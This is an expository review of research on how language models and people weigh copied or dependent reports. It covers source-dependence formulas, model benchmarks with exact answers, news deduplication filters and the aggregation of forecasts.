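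The wording of reports can still help show whether they share a source. Two texts with the same unusual phrase probably have a common origin, and Bara accepts that similarity can be informative. But two people who separately observe the same thing may describe it in nearly the same words, and a model can rewrite one press release in ten different styles. The theorem rules out a method that works in every case, but some methods may still work often.

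### Hidden dependence and opposite errors

A reliable record of each report's provenance would show whether the second report in Bara's example was a copy, but not whether reports with different origins are independent. Two datasets may sample the same population, two sensors may pick up the same interference, and two articles may rely on a common source that neither cites. In Broomell and Budescu's model of expert judgment, even experts with no data in common can make strongly correlated judgments. If two economic indicators have a correlation of 0.8, and each of two experts follows a different one without error, their judgments also have a correlation of 0.8.

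A language model's training data can act as an unrecorded source. A model asked to paraphrase a report may draw on its training to correct the report or add to it. Counting such a paraphrase as a pure copy would undervalue it. But if two models learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, giving them separate documents will not make their answers independent. Bara concludes that provenance has to cover all the information a model had access to, including its training data as well as the documents it retrieved.

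There is some evidence of such hidden links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models. Replacing the weaker members of a panel with better models could therefore make the panel's remaining mistakes more alike.

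Dependence can also increase the value of agreement. The effective number of sources is smaller than the actual number only when their errors are positively correlated, although Broomell and Budescu write that it is always smaller. If two sources' errors have a correlation of −0.3, the formula gives an effective number of 2/0.7, or about 2.86 independent sources, because when one source is too high the other tends to be too low.

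Suppose two yes-or-no medical tests are each wrong for 30% of patients. Half the patients have a fever, which is equally common with and without the disease. One test is wrong only for patients with a fever and the other only for patients without one, so they are never both wrong. If both tests come back positive, the patient certainly has the disease, whereas two independent tests would give a probability of only 0.845 at a base rate of 1/2. The formula correctly implies that these tests are worth more together than two independent ones, but it understates how much more. The tests' mistakes have a correlation of −0.43, so the formula treats them as 3.5 independent tests, which would give a probability of only 0.95.

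Large groups can't benefit much from this effect. If all pairs of errors among k sources have the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three sources and about −0.11 for ten. Kohli found no negative correlations among the 36 pairs of models in the panel, and the lowest was 0.16.

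## How language models weigh several reports in one prompt

The formulas for dependent sources require knowing how dependent the sources are. An assistant with six reports in its prompt usually has to judge this itself, and may not calculate anything explicitly. Experiments published between September and November 2026 measured how models use such reports. In one, every question had an exact right answer, even when the reports were only partly dependent.

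Earlier work was mainly about what persuades models. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, cite studies from 2024 onwards in which repetition, source labels and metadata all changed models' decisions. But it is hard to infer much from whether an answer changes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, point out that a model may have failed to detect a cue, detected it without acting on it, or used it but given more weight to something else. Shao and colleagues note that tests with a correct answer mostly used exact repeats, which should always be counted once. Such tests can't show whether a model gives the right weight to a report that is partly new.

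### A test with an exact answer

Shao and colleagues generated 2,976 questions, each about a made-up claim with a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each take a reading of whether the claim is true and then issue three reports of that reading. Errors can occur in the reading or the reporting, but any single report is correct 65% of the time.

The dependence level is the correlation between the errors of two reports from one source, as in the effective-number formula. The four levels differ in where the errors come from. At level 0, every error happens in the reporting, so all six reports are conditionally independent. At level 0.3, a reading is right about 75% of the time and a report misstates it about 20% of the time. At level 1, every error is in the reading, so a source's three reports always agree and are worth no more than one.

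The prompt gives the base rate, the error rates, the dependence level and the source of every report. This is enough to calculate the exact probability, so any difference between that probability and the model's answer is a mistake in combining the evidence.

The next table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth, measured in independent reports, and the weights that two of the models gave those three reports.

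| Dependence | Correct weight | Probability from this source alone, base rate 1/2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

When a source's reports split two to one, the two conflicting reports cancel, and the source counts as exactly one report. Suppose the base rate is 1/2 and the dependence is 0.3. One source reports "true" three times, and the other reports "true" twice and "false" once. Together, the two sources count as 2.70 independent reports, which gives odds of 5.3:1 and a probability of 0.84. Treating all six reports as independent would give 0.92.

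### The weights that models gave

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered within 0.001 of the exact probability on 2,974 and 2,975 of the 2,976 questions, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level of dependence, most severely at full dependence, where it gave three identical reports nearly the weight of three independent ones. GPT-6 Luna undercounted, repeating the base rate in more than half of its answers. A single weight describes Haiku's and Luna's answers only roughly, because neither model applied one consistently.

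These results do not necessarily mean that only the larger models can do the calculation, because Shao and colleagues ran Opus and Sol with reasoning on at low effort, and Haiku and Luna with it off. Two older open-weight models with no reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, also overcounted. At full dependence, Qwen gave three identical reports a combined weight of 3.4 and Gemma gave them 5.5, when the correct weight was 1.

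A follow-up also suggests that Haiku needed to write out the calculation to get it right. When the prompt told Haiku not to show any reasoning, its average answer shrank from 189 tokens (words or parts of words) to 15, and near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The follow-up took place at a different time, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop.

### Telling a model to count each source once

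A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. In the worked example, if each source's earliest report is "true", this rule gives 0.78, when the right answer is 0.84. If the second source's one "false" report comes first instead, the two sources cancel out and the rule gives 0.50, even though the six reports are the same.

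The next table shows how the instruction changed each model's error, measured as the mean squared distance from the exact probability. A minus sign means the answers improved.

| Dependence | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 | −0.002 |
| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 | −0.003 |

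Opus and Sol followed the instruction on every question, so their answers had the same error as the rule. An increase of 0.044 means that answers that had been almost exact were now typically about 0.21 away from the right probability.

Haiku also followed the instruction on most questions. Whether this helped depended on how large its errors had been without the instruction. Its error rose from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent, but fell from 0.031 to 0.001 when they were fully dependent, the case in which the rule is exactly right.

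Luna improved even though it almost never followed the rule. With independent reports, it gave the rule's answer on only one of the 415 questions where that answer differed from the base rate. But it repeated the base rate less often than before, and its error fell from 0.079 to 0.065. Its improvements at the other levels were too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the rule would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, but with independent reports the instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least.

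Part of the harm comes from using each source's earliest report. When reports are independent, taking the majority of each source's three reports and counting it once has an error of 0.019, compared with 0.045 for the earliest-report rule, because one early mistake no longer decides how the whole source is counted. At a dependence of 0.3, the errors are 0.005 and 0.024, and even treating all six reports as independent does better than the earliest-report rule, with an error of 0.009. Shao and colleagues calculated these figures directly and did not give the majority rule to the models.

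They did test a milder note, which warned against both overcounting and undercounting but gave no rule. It never raised a model's error by more than 0.0002, but it lowered Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stronger note. Grouping the reports by source instead of listing them in order of arrival changed the four models' average error by less than 0.002. It may be safest to give no instruction to a model that already weighs reports correctly, but a crude rule can help a model that overcounts badly if its sources mostly repeat one another.

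### Identifying a cue without using it

Ordinary text rarely includes error rates. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models 500 short fictional cases on questions such as whether a binder was in the upper or lower cabinet. In a typical comparison, two observers disagree, and one was right in seven of eight earlier checks while the other was right in four of eight. The case also describes where the reports came from and when the events happened, and the model must choose the better-supported answer.

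To measure a cue's effect, they varied only that cue and recorded how much the share of choices for one answer changed. Other prompts asked the models directly about the cue, such as which observer had the better record. The next table shows the effects, in percentage points, for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases.

| Model | Named the better observer | Swapping the track records | Separate instead of shared evidence | Order of the text |
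|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | −14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0.7 | 9 | −44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 | −8 |

A minus sign in the last column means the model favoured whichever report came later. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on the order of the paragraphs than on which observer had been more reliable, although it could nearly always name that observer. Swapping the observers' track records moved its choices by only 0.7 points even in cases where it named the more reliable observer correctly both before and after the swap, so failure to notice the track records does not explain the weak effect of reliability.

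However, naming the better observer is an easy test. In a separate set of questions, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal track records correctly 99% of the time but got both observers' exact scores right only 55% of the time. Weighing evidence requires some idea of how much better one source is, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Most of these questions have no single correct answer, so a larger effect is not necessarily better. The track records are a partial exception. When there are only two possible answers, a report from an observer who is right half the time provides no evidence, while a report from one who is right seven times out of eight has a likelihood ratio of about 7. The model should therefore side with the better observer unless something else in the case outweighs this. If swapping the observers' track records never changes the model's answer, that looks like a mistake.

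The independence figures are harder to interpret, because a forced choice can hide a large change in probability. A model that moves from 0.6 to 0.9 gives the same answer, while one that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses it. GPT-6 Sol seems to take shared origins into account in at least some cases. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, where two speakers relayed reports, tracing the reports to separate records instead of one moved its choices by 42 points. Independence had an effect of only 0.7 points in another test, probably because the observers' track records moved Sol's choices by 94 points and left little room for independence to change the answer.

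The test with speakers also separates the effect of repetition from the effect of new evidence. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 3 points when a report was repeated, by 1 point when another speaker passed on the same record, and by 75 points when that speaker had a separate record, which is close to how a careful reader would respond. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 17, 10 and 27, so repetition alone had more than half the effect of a separate record.

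Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the facts they already had. Swapping the track records initially had an effect of 1 point on Qwen3.5-27B, which rose to 26 points when the facts were restated just before the question. Arranging the same facts by source made no further difference. Adding a general rule to consider reliability, evidence quality, independence and timing raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at a similar level, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to track records in any version of the prompt.

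Making one cue more influential sometimes weakened another. Restating the facts lowered the effect of separate records on Qwen3.5-27B from 59 to 45 points, whereas the rule raised it to 73. Irrelevant text of similar length cut the effect of paragraph order from 42 to 16 points in Qwen3.5-27B but raised it from 17 to 35 in Qwen3.5-9B. A developer who adds a paragraph about source independence and sees better answers should therefore check whether an unrelated paragraph would have had the same effect.

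### Answers that a model has already rejected

On problems with verifiable answers, language models can recognize that a proposed answer is wrong and still adopt it when solving the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* tested 12 open-weight models with proposed answers from tools or users. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. One prompt asks the model whether the proposed answer is valid, and another asks it to solve the problem with the same proposal in view. On logic puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

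The same experiments measured how models combine new information with an existing opinion. A model that followed Bayes' rule would keep its existing log-odds in full. On arithmetic problems, nine of the models kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of their existing log-odds when given a proposed answer, and they kept less when the proposal came from a tool than from a user.

If a model treats each new report this way, it will mishandle both independent and duplicated evidence. Suppose it keeps 0.4 of its current log-odds each time it reads a new report, and it reads the two reports of the running example in turn. The first report takes it from 1/2 to 2/3, or log-odds of 0.69. When it reads the second, it shrinks the 0.69 to 0.28 and adds another 0.69, reaching a probability of 0.73. That is too low if the reports are independent, where the correct answer is 0.80, and too high if both come from one document,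 where it is 0.67. More reports of the same strength could never take the model above 0.76, even if all were independent.

The running example is only an illustration, since the measured range comes from arithmetic. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a second agreeing message adds less than the first and that the order of messages matters. Its formula predicts the same discount whether or not the two messages share a source, so a developer should not take a model's weak response to a second report as a sign that the model has recognized a duplicate.

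### The same words in one record or four

How a retrieval system splits documents can also change how much weight a model gives them. Liu and colleagues showed small open-weight models four 40-word passages supporting one side of a question, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. When all the passages came from one document, splitting them into four records raised the supported side's probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. This probability is the model's relative preference between two prepared answers, so it may differ from the number the model would give if asked.

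Some of the effect came from the extra headings and labels that come with four records. In a stricter version, every prompt contained the same six slots, and the text filled either one slot or four. All the effects were still in the expected direction, but they shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points.

The direction was less predictable in a test with fictional product descriptions. Four texts restated the same three facts in different styles, so together they contained no more evidence than one. Presenting them as separate records raised support for the product by 27 points in Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. When the four texts came from separate sources, merging them lowered Qwen3-8B's support by 41 points with the records in one order and raised it by 50 points with the order reversed, an average change of 4 points.

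These four models have at most about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, and larger models may be less sensitive to layout. A developer still can't assume that putting duplicates into one record will reduce their influence at all, let alone by the right amount.

### Why stated dependence is easier to use

Shao and colleagues came closest to testing the same models with and without the figures. On 998 of their questions, they withheld the dependence level and the error rates at each stage, and instead described the dependence in words at one of four levels. Opus and Sol had both been within 0.001 of the exact probability on all 998 when given the figures, but without them Opus was that close on only 319 and Sol on 435.

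This drop exaggerates the problem, because the models no longer had the numbers that determine the exact answer, and even a sensible estimate would rarely match it to within 0.001. Both models still gave agreeing reports relatively less weight when the words described stronger dependence. At the level corresponding to 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86, close to the correct 1.70. So a verbal description was enough for these models to adjust in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

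The prompt still helped them a lot, however, by stating the base rate, how reliable each report was, and which reports shared a source. In Zhang and colleagues' cases, the relevant facts are scattered through a story, and the final question is only which answer the evidence supports better. A model can give a reasonable-sounding answer without comparing track records or tracing reports to their origins. Zhang and colleagues' general rule added no facts about the case, yet it made the two larger Qwen models give much more weight to the track records. This suggests that those models had the information but didn't apply it without being prompted.

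A deeper obstacle in some cases, experiments suggest, is that a correct judgment inside a model can have almost no influence on its final answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found a signal in a Llama model's internal activity that showed whether the model judged a proposed answer valid, but altering that signal left the final answer almost unchanged. In a Gemma model, altering the corresponding signal did change the answer.

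Reasoning may matter as much as wording. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning off and the commercial models on their providers' own settings, so the models that ignored track records most completely may have had the least opportunity to reason about them. Also, no model took both tests. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 were tested on the stories, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the calculations, so differences between the models could explain part of the contrast between the results.

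In both tests, the prompt specifies which reports share an origin. Retrieved documents often don't include this information, so a model has to infer a common origin and estimate how reliable it is before doing any arithmetic. A model that does Shao and colleagues' calculation perfectly could still fail at this step. In Liu and colleagues' product descriptions, programs that look for matching wording missed every shared origin. A program that compared meanings found them, but the texts followed deliberate templates, which made shared origins easier to detect than they would be on the web.

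Nobody can calculate an exact probability for most real questions, but the outcomes eventually become known. Shao and colleagues show that a developer can use these outcomes to test an instruction by having the model answer the same questions with and without it. The difference in Brier score estimates how much the instruction helps, even if the dependence between the reports is unknown. Chance in the outcomes makes this estimate noisier than one from the artificial test, so it requires more questions. The developer also has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

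## False confidence from copied and shared-origin reports

People also count shared evidence more than once, even when they know exactly how the reports overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally accurate computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased guess. One group of 47 participants saw the four guesses, and another 47 saw A's guess and three messages, each giving the average of A's guess and one of the others.

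In one round, the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group should average them and answer 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. B's message of 10.5 is the average of A's guess of 12 and B's own guess, so B's guess was 9, and the same step recovers the other two guesses. Both groups therefore had the same information and should have given the same answer. A participant who simply averages the four messages answers 9.88, which gives A's guess 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

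Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.05 for the first group and 0.68 for the second, on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the simple average of the messages. Most people in the second group were close to one end of the scale or the other. Higher rewards lowered that group's median only to 0.65, but with only two messages it fell to 0.00. In another version, the same people saw both kinds of messages, and the vast majority answered correctly. The arithmetic was as hard as before, so the second group's main difficulty had been noticing that A's guess kept recurring.

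*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes a related mistake, the failure to distinguish a true consensus from a false one. Shao and colleagues cite both papers for the human behaviour that led developers to tell models to count each source once.

### Copied news stories

Copies are common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) took a random sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found nearly identical text at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and left out many articles' copies.

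They also classified 150 of the matched pairs. Of these, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 were material shared between papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated content, 8 were the same press release and one came from an aggregator. The other 27 matched only because of standard text such as login pages. Someone who looked only for agency stories would miss more than half of the genuine copies.

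Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copied reports as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to use. Each model read reports of a claim from invented outlets and answered whether it was true or false. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
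|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion) are small models, and both ran in compressed versions. The two Gemini models date from 2025, so none of the four is close to the best models of late 2026.

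The two small models clearly counted copies as extra evidence. Going from one report to three copies changed Llama's answer from false to true on 52 claims and phi4's on 55, and neither model changed any answer the other way. The forced choice doesn't explain this, because when phi4 could also answer "unsure", the share of claims it accepted still rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies. The smaller increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance.

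Both the repetition and the different outlet names mattered. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Ten copies persuaded both small models less often than three did, so these models did not simply add up the reports.

Accepting a claim more often after three differently worded reports may be reasonable, because the prompt left open whether they had a common source. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the claims when the reports were worded differently and 76% when they were identical copies, a difference that is at least in the right direction.

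### Thirty-two readings of one memo

False confidence can also come from the program that combines a model's reports. Bara made more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class model, mostly asking it to estimate a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. The memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth on an earlier figure, so the model had to calculate the total. Even a correctly calculated total differed from the company's true revenue by a random error.

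Bara used a formula to combine up to 32 of these estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated the estimates as independent, coverage (the share of intervals that contained the true revenue) across 300 companies fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo.

Coverage fell because the interval became much narrower while the estimate hardly improved. True revenue was typically around 500, and the typical error of the average fell only from about 96 with one report to 87 with 32 reports. If the errors had been independent, the typical error would have fallen by a factor of √32, to about 17.

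A second test kept the number of reports at 16. When all of them came from one memo, the independence formula's coverage was 0.400. When each report had its own memo, coverage was 0.927, the same as for a formula that accounted for the memos. The large number of reports was therefore harmless when each had separate evidence behind it.

With up to 32 reports on one memo, tracking the memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. Also correcting for the model's tendency to repeat its own reading errors raised coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara tried this second correction only after seeing the first fall short, but estimated its size on 100 companies outside the test.

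The experiment used one model and one kind of memo, and it tested a pooling formula, not the model's judgment about how to combine reports. However, a developer who runs several sub-agents on the same document and multiplies their likelihood ratios makes the same independence assumption.

### Several papers from one trial

Medical papers can share an origin without being copies, because one clinical trial may produce a main report and several later analyses. Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested how models count such papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026). In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the STRIVE trial had produced a main report and a later analysis, while the ARISE trial had studied different patients.

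GPT-5.5 chose the ARISE paper in all ten calls when asked which of the two additional papers was independent of the STRIVE report. In five separate calls, it was asked to judge the combined evidence from the main STRIVE report and the later STRIVE analysis, and it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration every time. The same thing happened in cases about asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 made no errors when the added evidence was an exact repeat or when there was none, so its difficulty was with new papers from a trial it had already counted.

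This resembles how people behaved in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, where they could do the required arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to. But the evidence is thin. The 15 calls covered only three medical claims, and repeated calls on the same input mostly show that the model is consistent. Krishna and colleagues also measured a yes-or-no label, which doesn't show how overconfident the model was. A later analysis can justify slightly more confidence, even though it isn't a second trial.

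A final judge doesn't necessarily prevent false confidence in systems with several agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed and reported their conclusions. The system accepted a rumour more than half of the time, whether it took a majority vote or had a judge review the reports. The judge could see the original material but still accepted conclusions that rested on the same unverified connection.

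### Removing near-duplicates

A developer can remove copies before the model sees them. The detector Metales and colleagues used splits each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It links two articles if at least about 60% of the distinct sequences found in either article appear in both. Linked articles form a chain, and the model sees only the earliest report in each chain.

Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news stream with 500 true claims and 171 false ones. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. The next table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

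| Model | False claims, all reports | False claims, one per chain | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The gain was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to accept the first report anyway. Missed copies limited the gain for all the models. The detector finds 92% of lightly edited copies, but with ten copies it has a 57% chance of missing at least one, and the model then receives at least two reports that appear separate. Someone spreading a false claim can therefore make it more likely to be accepted by sending out more copies.

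The simulation also favours the filter, because every false claim had ten copies while most chains of true reports had only one article. If outlets copied true claims just as heavily, removing the copies would probably lose more true claims.

Discounting copies can lower accuracy when the copied source is good. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that any rule that discounts a group of agreeing agents loses accuracy when the group is right. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found a similar pattern in web data. It identified 11 stock-market sites that all took their data from one company, whose figures were 92% accurate. On flight-information sites, copied data was sometimes only 53% accurate, and removing the copies improved the results more than it did for stocks.

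I don't think this justifies counting copies as evidence. A source that is usually right should get a large weight because of its record, and the number of copies is a poor substitute for that record. *Data Fusion* (2015) looked at online bookstores whose listings more than ten other stores had probably copied. A vote among these bookstores was right only 58% of the time.

### Recognizing rewritten copies

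Removing near-duplicates fails when a language model rewrites the copies. Metales and colleagues had three models each rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. Their text detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals.

They therefore built a second test, which treats a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new compared with an earlier report on a similar topic. It caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports about the same event. When the rewriting model added a few invented names, figures or quotations, the test caught 74%.

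Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on about 15,000 real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. They used only the two small models.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
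| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those copies. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. They are better than one might expect from the simulation, partly because a rewrite joins the chain if it resembles any copy already in it, and partly because the test's misses were concentrated on a few articles.

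Llama stopped accepting about three in ten of the true claims it had previously accepted, apparently because it had relied on seeing copies of them. This is a real drawback for a system that needs to learn true news, but the copies had never been a good reason to believe those claims.

Ordinary journalism is a harder case than machine rewriting. A reporter who works from an agency story or a press release usually adds names and figures, and the second test recognized only 11 of 63 such articles (17%). Measuring overlap in wording worked better, because some reporters keep long passages of the original. In a random pair of one derived and one independent article, the derived one has more overlap in wording about 90% of the time. Comparing names and numbers ranks the pair correctly only a little over 60% of the time.

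When a detector does catch such an article, deleting it loses whatever the reporter found out. The test also can't detect contradictions. If one article says a minister confirmed a story and another says she denied it, the names may all match, and the filter would then drop the second as a copy.

Comparing the meaning of reports doesn't solve the problem either. Bara had a program group four reports by the similarity of their written explanations and counted each group as one source. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.43, while raising the number of memos the reports were based on from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Every similarity threshold either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos or split at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo.

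Bara's test was deliberately artificial because its explanations came from templates and included no details from the individual memos. Real reports usually contain more clues, as the results with names and numbers show.

Shared mistakes are another clue that sources are not independent. Independent sources often agree on a correct answer because there is only one, but they rarely make the same unusual mistake. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* describes earlier methods that used shared false values to find copying between websites. In *Data Fusion*, an algorithm classified 508 of 2,916 pairs of bookstores as likely to be dependent, where both stores in each pair listed at least ten of the same books. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying between language models, since similar training can also cause it.

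### Telling the model where reports came from

A developer can also keep the copies in the prompt and label the origin of every report. Metales and colleagues tried this with the 80 false claims about invented people. The table again shows the share each model accepted.

| Reports and label | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, no label | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
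| Note that all are reprints of one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Table listing the same original source for each | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| False note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three different wordings, no label | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Note that all are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Labels had little effect on phi4, while Llama and Gemini Flash responded more to the table than to the note. Gemini Pro's drop from 76% to 0% was too large. Three reprints of a story are worth as much as the story itself, and Pro had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, so its rate should have fallen only to about 64%. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. When "unsure" was an option, Pro chose it for every claim with the note. It seems to have treated the label as a warning about the story, when the label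 only gave the number of sources.

The false claim of independence didn't make any of the models significantly more willing to accept copies, so it did little damage, at least in this test. Wrongly labeling independent reports as copies can do more harm, since it could lead a model like Gemini Pro to reject true news.

Krishna and colleagues had better results with a label that kept the separate evidence. They gave the models an identifier for each trial and told them to combine papers by trial, with all the papers still visible. In two further medical cases, GPT-5.5 counted a same-trial paper as independent corroboration in four out of five calls without the identifiers and instruction, and in none with them. It still used the paper from a separate trial in every call. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the mistake in all five calls.

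This remedy suits medicine unusually well because many trials have registration numbers that connect their publications. News articles have no comparable number for a story's original source. As Krishna and colleagues note, the *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, already tells reviewers to link reports of the same study and keep the useful information from each.

Statements about sources can also make a model give too little weight to separate evidence. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shao and colleagues, found that such statements reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds in models that merge the reports of several agents. A reduction of 0.12 would lower a probability of 2/3 to 0.64, which is a small loss if the statements prevent serious double counting.

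In a system of agents, the developer can record where each report comes from as it is produced. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. Later agents could then check whether two reports depend on the same inference, and if that inference turns out to be wrong, the system could find the conclusions that need correcting.

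Outside sources may have reasons not to supply such a record. Bara points out that if independent reports get more weight, sources benefit from hiding what they have in common. Honest sources may also need secrecy. For example, a journalist may want to show that two reports have different informants without naming either. Cryptography might make such a proof possible, but Bara leaves the design to future work.

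None of the remedies that Metales and colleagues tested works when two sources agree on a false claim and write separate reports. A filter that removes copies has nothing to remove in this case, so phi4 accepted 61% of these claims with the filter and 62% without it. With Llama, the filter removed copies of true claims but none of the false reports, which raised the false share of the claims Llama accepted from 23% to 30%. A simple rule that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources let through 99% of the false claims from colluding sources and rejected half of the true claims. Metales and colleagues suggest also checking who owns the outlets and when each report appeared, but they haven't tested whether this would expose collusion.

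## Combining forecasts from several AI models or runs

An AI forecasting system may ask one model for a probability ten times, or ask models from several companies once each, and then combine the answers into a single number. As with human forecasters, the average can be too cautious because the forecasts draw on different information or because each one is underconfident. Only underconfidence would justify making an individual forecast more extreme.

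Suppose ten runs of a model each give a probability of 0.7 to a claim with a base rate of 1/2. If each run found separate evidence, the combined odds are more than 4,000:1. If all ten read the same articles and judged them correctly, the combined probability is still 0.7. If they read the same articles but the model consistently reports log-odds that are too small by a factor of √3, the corrected probability is 0.81, whether there are ten runs or one.

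A developer with a record of past questions can fit an extremizing factor to single runs to tell whether the average needs extremizing because the model is underconfident or because the runs used separate evidence. An underconfident model needs roughly the same factor for one run as for the average of ten. If separate evidence is the cause, single runs need no correction, and the factor for the average grows with the number of runs.

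### Ten runs, a supervisor and a factor of √3

The AIA Forecaster, built by Alur and colleagues, uses ten agents that normally all run on OpenAI's o3 model. Each agent searches the news independently and gives a probability. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, lists their disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, for example by looking up a base rate. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise keeps the plain average of the ten.

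The last step multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3, the factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derived for large groups whose overlap is unknown. Alur and colleagues call this step Platt scaling. In general, Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another, and developers usually learn both numbers from past outcomes. If the added number is zero and the forecast is an average of log-odds, the formula is the same as extremizing away from 50%. The same arithmetic can therefore recalibrate a single forecast or extremize a panel's average.

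Alur and colleagues tested the steps on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, with revisions from the searching supervisor | 0.1125 |
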